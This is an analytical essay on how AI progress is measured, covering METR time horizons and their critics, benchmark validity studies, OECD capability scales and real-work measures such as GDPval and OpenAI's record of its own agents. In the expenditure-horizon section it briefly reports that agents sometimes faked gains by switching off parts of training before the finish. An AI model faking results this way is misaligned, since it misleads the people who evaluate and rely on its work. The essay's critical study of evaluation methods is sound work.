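The highest time horizons depend on few tasks. To find the length at which a strong model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and these are mostly long. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original data, the range that the leading models reached during 2025. It adds that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but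 METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The shortage widens the margins of error. On the original suite, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January note says its author has no idea whether the true value is three and a half hours or six and a half. The new suite narrowed the interval, but METR (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

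### Whether the tasks resemble real work

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He begins with differences between the tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues list themselves. Because a program scores every task, the tasks leave little room for judgement. None involves other people or other AI agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

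Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 yes-or-no features and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a "messiness" score from 0 to 16. Witkin points out that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

Kwa and colleagues reply that messiness lowers the success rate without slowing its growth. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. Yet on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. A rise of that size means that models had passed 30% on the shorter messy tasks by May 2025.

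This reply rests on tasks that cover only a narrow range of messiness. Their average messiness score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether progress is as fast on work that messy. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

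A small experiment on METR's own software gives the objection more weight. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's code repositories and timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while a contractor needed 93 minutes. Three AI models made about 30 attempts at the same task between them, and all failed. The models' success rates were broadly consistent with the contractors' times and much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project. An employer who assumes it means two hours of an experienced employee's time will expect too much of the model.

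Witkin also suspects contamination. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite, and found public solutions for 11 of them and public tasks in another ten. If a model has memorized the solution to a task, completing that task may not show any ability.

METR (2026) later recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 whose descriptions and solutions it knew to be public. The 50% horizons generally changed by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. The check suggests that contamination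 does not explain the general trend. But METR counted only 18% of its HCAST tasks as public, while Witkin counted 34% of HCAST as a whole, so the tasks METR kept may include some that he would exclude.

### Whether a few engineers can set the scale

Witkin considers the human times a worse problem than contamination. METR recruited HCAST's 140 engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used about three successful attempts per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers at large. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

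The pay scheme partly counteracted this incentive. By Witkin's own account, a successful baseliner received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that time. At $80 an hour, on a task averaging four hours, these bonuses would be $160 and $320, while an extra hour of slow work would earn $80. Someone with no hope of being fastest could still gain by taking longer. Kwa and colleagues worry instead that the scheme encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up, because they expected to earn more by moving on to other tasks.

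METR does not claim that its baseliners represent all engineers. Rein told Filan that METR wanted people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise, because timing people picked at random from the street, who do not do this work, would be useless. The numbers are small partly because collecting human times takes so much effort. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years.

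METR's stronger defence is that errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect individual horizons. If its baseliners all took twice as long as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving all the horizons would delay the projected arrival of one-month tasks by only about 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

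Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they do change the slope. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes. If the longest tasks really took half as long as METR thinks, the long-run trend would lose about one of those 13 doublings. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes. Only five doublings separate it from Claude Opus 4.5, so the same mistake would account for a fifth of the apparent progress between them. METR's January note raises this concern and credits it to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author. Because most of the long tasks have only estimated times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

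Any such error could make the horizons too long or too short. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest in noisy data are probably overestimated, which would make the top horizons too long. One rough correction lowered them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because people who would have needed longer often gave up. Witkin's objection therefore barely weakens the claim that horizons have grown enormously since 2019, but it is a good reason to distrust the exact horizons of the newest models.

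### Whether time measures difficulty

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the vertical axis itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), they praise the care that went into METR's tasks and technical paper but call the combination of duration and accuracy arbitrary. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length, while the time they need to answer a question depends on its complexity, their knowledge of the subject and the tools they have. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people an average of 30 seconds per task and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might score 50% on both. Its four-minute horizon would then reflect only METR's choice of tasks.

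METR's rule about splitting tasks deals with the word-counting example. Several people could each count part of a long passage, so METR would not treat the count as a long task. Other factors still influence human time, and METR accepts that a horizon always depends on the set of tasks and on the people it timed. METR also reports that the method may not work at all on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation there between a job's pay, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and how often a model succeeded. METR does not explain this result in its January note.

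Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the link between human working time and difficulty for AI in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They used METR's data on 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Their method predicted results left out of the fitting better than a close variant of METR's method did.

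They found that human time is a good guide to difficulty over the full range of tasks but a poor one between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Reading time may be part of the reason. In recordings of people at work, Kwa and colleagues found that reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of five to 15 minutes.

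These results support part of the objection. GPT-4, Marcus and Davis's example, has a horizon in the flat region, where a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in minutes. But human time tracks difficulty well on longer and shorter tasks, which it would not do if it were as arbitrary as they suggest.

### The 50% threshold

Marcus returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. He argues that the main problem with generative AI is unreliability, which a chart based on 50% success does not address. He also rejects the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart by becoming too capable for its tasks, because the chart would still have plenty of room if METR required 80% or 95% success.

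METR agrees that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all tasks of that length. Its January note says that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before automation is worthwhile. METR does not publish horizons at such levels because its suite cannot measure them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could succeed on more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Extending the curve from the worked example to 99% would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but METR has too few suitable tasks to test that figure.

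The 80% horizon is also not a fully separate measure of reliability, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because better results on short tasks made the curve steeper and lowered the predictions for long ones. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

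Marcus is therefore right that 50% horizons give little information about reliability. He is also partly right about remaining room, since the suite has many more tasks near a model's 80% horizon than near its 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% trends have matched, but it has no measurements at 95% or 99% to confirm this.

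### Software and other kinds of work

Marcus and Davis also object that people apply the chart to everything a person can do in a given time, although METR tested only software tasks. They blame METR's publicity and social media for this and credit the technical paper with stating its limits. They expect results to be weaker in fields where developers cannot check answers automatically and so cannot produce training data as easily.

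Rein gave Filan several reasons for METR's choice. METR is most concerned about AI systems speeding up AI research, which depends heavily on programming. Checking software with programs also takes far less effort than judging fiction. Developers put much of their effort into these fields, and Rein accepted that this could make models look more capable than they are in other fields. He thought that if the training methods were general, developers might extend them to other work fairly easily, but he called this an open question.

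METR later applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with 122 minutes on the original software suite. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so anyone reporting a horizon in hours needs to say what kind of work it covers.

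## The case that no set of tests represents general ability

Supporters of the ECI and of time horizons accept that their measures cover only some kinds of task, and hope to widen that coverage with more and better tasks. Sceptics think more tasks would not help, because no collection of tasks can represent general ability.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues set out this view in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system, with one for carrots and another for things you find on a wall. The last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and her colleagues think a benchmark of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" fails as the museum does, because its contents are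 finite, specific and tied to a particular context. They leave aside artificial general intelligence and dispute only claims of generality within a single skill. If they are right about vision or language alone, the claim that a battery covers all mental abilities is even harder to defend.

### How the tasks came together

Much of the evidence from Raji and colleagues concerns how researchers chose the tasks in two influential cases. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs for testing object recognition, and one of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories came from 12 branches of WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. For the GLUE family of language tests, researchers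 informally asked colleagues for ideas and screened those ideas largely on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats. Raji and colleagues call the results "samples of convenience".

They contrast this with the shared tests of the 1980s, when researchers at IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA began to compare programs for speech recognition and machine translation on common data. Those researchers could check a test against a job that somebody wanted done. "Language understanding" is not such a job, so nothing outside the test can show whether its tasks are the right ones.

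Adding tasks would not solve this, in their view, because understanding a sentence often requires knowledge of the world. The rules of a language are fairly self-contained, but knowledge of the world is open-ended, so a test that depends on it can never cover all of it.

How benchmark questions are chosen is a more serious objection than their finite number. Pollsters describe millions of people by questioning a thousand, but they have a way of choosing that thousand that benchmark makers lack.

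### Sampling without a list

Calling a set of tests representative has no meaning until someone defines a population of tasks and decides how much each one counts. In a household survey, statisticians start from a list of households and give each one a known chance of selection, which lets them calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole country. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, and it is unclear how to count the entries. Multiplying two numbers could be one task, or a separate task for every pair of numbers.

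Suppose a model can complete 90% of clerical tasks and 20% of nursing tasks. If people spend equal numbers of hours on each kind of work, weighting by hours gives the model a score of 55%. If a catalogue lists four clerical tasks for every nursing task and each entry counts once, the score is 76%. Each score is correct for its own population of tasks, and neither is a better measure of the model's general ability. Researchers who draw their tasks from databases of occupations avoid part of this difficulty, but only by limiting their claim to paid work.

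The tasks benchmarks leave out also differ systematically from those they include. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that most benchmarks, like METR's, consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, unlike much of the work people do. Lee expects this difference to matter more as models attempt work that lasts weeks or months, and warns that the abilities we can measure may diverge from the ones we care about. A larger sample of easily checked tasks would have the same bias.

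### Construct validity and how to test it

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure personality, which they cannot observe directly. They developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In its terms, GSM8K uses a task (school word problems) and a metric (an exact match with the right answer) to measure a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning). The score measures performance on the task, and any claim about the phenomenon requires further evidence.

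Some of that evidence comes from the test's content. Content validity requires the tasks to cover every important aspect of the phenomenon. Raji and colleagues fault GLUE on this point because its tasks omit pragmatics (how context changes what a sentence conveys) and do not properly test negation.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance elsewhere or later. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator, so its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues conclude that a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

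Two other checks compare tests with each other. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to agree, and discriminant validity requires tests of different abilities to agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks to AI. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. After excluding eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, they compared how the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

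The reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, as convergent validity requires. But the knowledge benchmarks agreed with the reasoning benchmarks about as well as each group agreed internally, so the two groups failed the discriminant check. Desai and colleagues found the same result in the models' answers to individual questions. They predicted these answers for pairs of benchmarks, assuming either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. The second assumption improved the predictions slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks.

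They also found tests that may have the wrong label. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a new model, so an improvement in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

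A test's scoring method can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Rankings were especially similar among tests in which another language model marks the answers.

Not all of these results support the sceptics. Reasoning and knowledge tests may rank models alike because the tests are poor, or because one general ability drives performance on both. The second explanation would support using a single index, but Desai and colleagues did not separate out this common factor. Bias tests disagreed widely with each other, but "bias" may cover several things that a model can get right or wrong independently. The sceptics have stronger support in cases like BBQ, where both the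 questions and the correlations cast doubt on the label.

### What 445 benchmarks report about themselves

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers supply evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. They answered a standard set of questions about each one.

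| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

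Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested terms, such as "harmlessness". Many test makers also used whatever data was easy to obtain for some or all of their tasks. The review puts the rate of this practice at 27.0% in one place, but its figures elsewhere add up to 39.3%.

The percentages are approximate, since the experts had to use their judgement. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the ones it covers may not be typical of those behind the best-known trend lines. The review shows that evidence of validity is often missing, but a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

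Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably inflated its scores. Their main concern is that people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning. This suggests that giving many benchmarks narrower names is a higher priority than writing new questions for them.

### Separate scales for separate abilities

One possible response is to score each ability separately. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators cover nine human abilities, each with its own five-level scale. Level 1 describes problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 describes the full human ability.

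According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped the OECD develop the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. To rate AI on a scale, the experts look for the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. They use benchmark results where these exist, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. The middle levels often have standard tests, but many of the upper levels and whole areas such as creativity and social interaction do not, so the experts rely on their own judgement there.

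The table gives the ratings for November 2024 from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Scale | Level | Main reason AI was not rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, and invented facts |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from contact with the world |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models rarely depart far from existing human work |
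| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the appearance of objects |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too unreliable |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor evaluation of its own knowledge |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with many steps, and work with people |

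This approach meets part of the sceptics' objection. The OECD defines its population as the abilities that people use at work, and it does not have to weight the nine abilities because it does not average them. Separate ratings also show differences that an average would hide. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports that language models led on the Language scale but reached only level 1 in problem solving, where older systems based on explicit rules reached level 2. Google's game-playing program AlphaZero set the rating for creativity. These differences between kinds of system are compatible with what Desai and colleagues found, because that study tested only language models.

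The sampling problem still arises within each scale, because a single level combines several aspects of an ability. According to the OECD's method chapter, a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, but the overview requires only most of them. Language models received a 3 for language under the looser rule, despite their weak reasoning and inability to keep learning. The stricter rule would probably have given them a 2. Experts working on different scales also disagreed about how hard it will be to stop language models inventing facts. The knowledge scale puts the solution at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that future versions may need to resolve it.

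The scales are also poorly suited to tracking trends. Their designers put past achievements in the lower levels and unsolved problems in the upper ones, so ratings were likely to fall near the middle, and every one was 2 or 3. Each rating describes the best system of any kind, not a particular model. Five levels also leave little room to show change. The top ECI score rose by about 20 points between December 2024 and June 2026, which might appear as one step or none on these scales. The ratings did not cover later reasoning models such as o3, which the OECD left for an update planned for early 2026.

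The OECD intends the scales for broader questions, especially about jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares AI's level on each scale with the level an occupation requires, and treats a small gap as a sign that AI could affect the occupation within five to ten years. The gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work. This use makes the scales easier to judge, because people can later check whether the occupations with small gaps were the ones that changed.

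### When prediction is enough

Supporters of benchmarks can make a similar argument. An optician's chart is not a representative sample of the things people look at, but it is useful if it identifies drivers who cannot read road signs. Similarly, if the ECI reliably predicted how much of a company's programming a model could take over, it would hardly matter that researchers chose its tests haphazardly. Raji and colleagues object to the claim that a benchmark measures general ability, which a successful prediction about programming would not establish. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

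This reply works only if supporters say which outcome the test predicts and then measure that outcome separately, for enough models to reveal a relationship. Suitable data is scarce. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records on 62 systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, too few to support the forecast. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the collection, and Costa warns against counting repeated results from one programme as independent confirmation. Costa selected the systems and does not claim they represent all releases, so the proportions could differ in a fuller record.

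The best evidence so far is the close match that Ho and colleagues found between their capability scores and METR's time horizons, but this shows only that one set of tests predicts another. Both sets favour tasks with checkable answers, so their results could match closely even if both leave out the same parts of real work. Checking whether the scores predict performance in real work requires data on workplace outcomes.

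A correlation over several years would not be enough either. Newer models score higher on most tests, and businesses use AI more each year, so scores and use would rise together even if the tests measured nothing that businesses need. A stricter check would compare models released at about the same time to see whether those with higher scores also do better on the outcome. The accuracy required depends on the use. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist classifying irises, while someone deciding which wild mushrooms to eat might need 99%.

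A test that predicts well today can also stop predicting well. Bean and colleagues explain that developers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so models gradually fit the test even if nobody trains on its questions. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination. Supporters who rely on a benchmark's predictions therefore need to recheck them with each new generation of models.

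## The case for measuring AI on real work

Checking a benchmark's predictions requires a record of what AI accomplishes in workplaces, and some researchers and commentators think that record should be the main measure of AI progress. People who ask how fast AI is improving mostly want to know what it will do to jobs, companies and research, and a test score is only a substitute for that. Lee writes that test scores don't capture how tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, how goals can change during a project, and how colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

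Several measures now come closer to these conditions than ordinary benchmarks do, but the closer they come, the less control researchers have over which tasks the models attempt and how the results are judged.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI published in September 2025, takes its tasks from paid occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total wages and kept only those that consist mostly of computer work, which left 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional, such as a legal brief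 or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

In GDPval, graders compare a model's work with that of a professional in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. When GDPval launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so GDPval may soon no longer distinguish between the best models.

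GDPval partly solves the sampling problem, because it names a population of tasks and uses official statistics to choose occupations. But the professionals still chose which of their tasks to submit. Each request also contains everything the model needs, and the model delivers its work once, with no client who changes the brief and no colleague to consult.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Its 240 projects include animations, architectural drawings and small computer games. They took the freelancers an average of 29 hours, with a median of about 12. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Developers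 have released much stronger models since, so this figure applies only to autumn 2025.

The best scores on these two tests were 47.6% and 2.5%, within about a month of each other. Both test makers could fairly claim to have measured real work, but the freelance projects were longer, and many called for video, sound or three-dimensional models, which the agents of the time handled badly. Test makers who take tasks from the economy therefore still face the problem of choosing which ones to use.

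### What an agent achieves for the same money

To measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR gives people and AI agents the same open-ended problem and compares what they achieve for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the study, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

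METR estimated the cost of human progress on the contest by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR calls the $2,500 figure very uncertain. It also estimates that all the human work on the contest cost about $250,000. But a 33-fold speed-up equals some 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost almost $900,000 at $2,500 each. If both estimates are right, the early gains must have been much cheaper.

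An agent usually finds some cheap improvements and then gets less and less for its money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement, and the agent is the better buy only below it. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, starting from the record of March 2026, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Spending $3,300 on human work buys a gain of about 1.3%. The full $10,000 would buy about 4% from people, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

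The method counts the cost of failed experiments and gives credit for partial success, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. Its results need careful checking because agents sometimes faked gains, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The results cover one problem, where volunteers had already found the easy gains, and leave out newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The most important limit for forecasting, which both METR and The Decoder point out, is that the agents worked alone, while researchers normally use AI as a tool.

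### Trials with working programmers

In 2025, METR ran a trial of AI as a tool for software developers. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Otherwise, programmers would have used AI where they expected it to help, and differences between the tasks would have distorted the comparison. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they felt it made them faster.

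METR later ran a follow-up study with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed up developers materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work. If AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, but the programmer withholds those five, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its raw data indicate.

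The other difficulty is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Someone who works on four tasks in parallel might finish them all in two hours. A trial that times each task separately would record two hours for each and could miss most of the gain. METR is changing the design and has explored estimating time savings from transcripts of coding agents' work.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

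AI companies can observe agents doing real work without running an experiment, because their own researchers use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported how often agents succeeded at tasks its research staff gave them between January and July. A November update extended the record to October. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

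Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table covers 1 August to 18 October, the period reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Those for technical questions and for training and test environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

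| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The kinds of work differ in breadth, and OpenAI did not match them for length, so part of the spread in success rates may come from some jobs being longer. Even so, an overall success rate depends heavily on what staff ask for. If requests are split evenly between monitoring and serving code, the average is 52%. If monitoring rises to three-quarters of the requests, the average rises to 65.5% with no change in the agents.

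In the September report, OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, rather than by timing people. An AI agent judged whether the task in each work session had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain and left points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off its chart. These rules reduce noise, but excluding uncertain sessions could bias the success rate, since success may be hardest to judge in open-ended work.

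The September and November figures are also based on different methods. The September success rates included tasks in which a researcher helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its methodology for the comparison between March and October, so figures from the two reports should not be plotted as a single trend.

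Interviews with staff provide details that the rates don't capture. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers complained about agents' poor research judgement and sloppy output that needed close review. They credited people with all the central ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

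### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. He compared 80% time horizons. He calculated a horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after raising the company's figure to allow for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. A similar chart from Google, covering a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, gave about nine minutes.

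Naam based the benchmark side on the relation between the ECI and METR's results, in which about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gave estimates of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its own. He also found that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, had predicted horizons more than 100 times longer than the real ones.

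A gap of 33 or 41 times is about five doublings. At five ECI points per doubling and 14 points a year, benchmark horizons grow that much in a little under two years. If horizons on real work grow equally fast, they will lag benchmark horizons by about two years. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap, so he also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly. According to him, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far less between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is the more important of his two claims, because slower growth would lengthen the delay every year.

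Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is broadly consistent with his view. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI has automated some parts of the process with people still involved.

### How much of the gap is real

Much of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their task times on different people. METR mostly timed people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers when working on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, a task that takes nine hours by METR's measure could take between half an hour and just under two hours by OpenAI's. The gap would then shrink from 33 times to between about two and seven times. Naam addresses this point, citing an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold and replying that the gaps he found are larger.

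This correction is uncertain. The comparison with maintainers covered only a few tasks in one organisation's software. OpenAI also described its estimates as just the time a human would take, without specifying how well that person knows the project. If the estimates are for a newcomer, the correction does not apply.

Naam's benchmark figures are also projections. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, and newcomers' slower work could explain the entire difference. But OpenAI's staff had newer models by October, so the ratio would probably be higher for models released at the same time.

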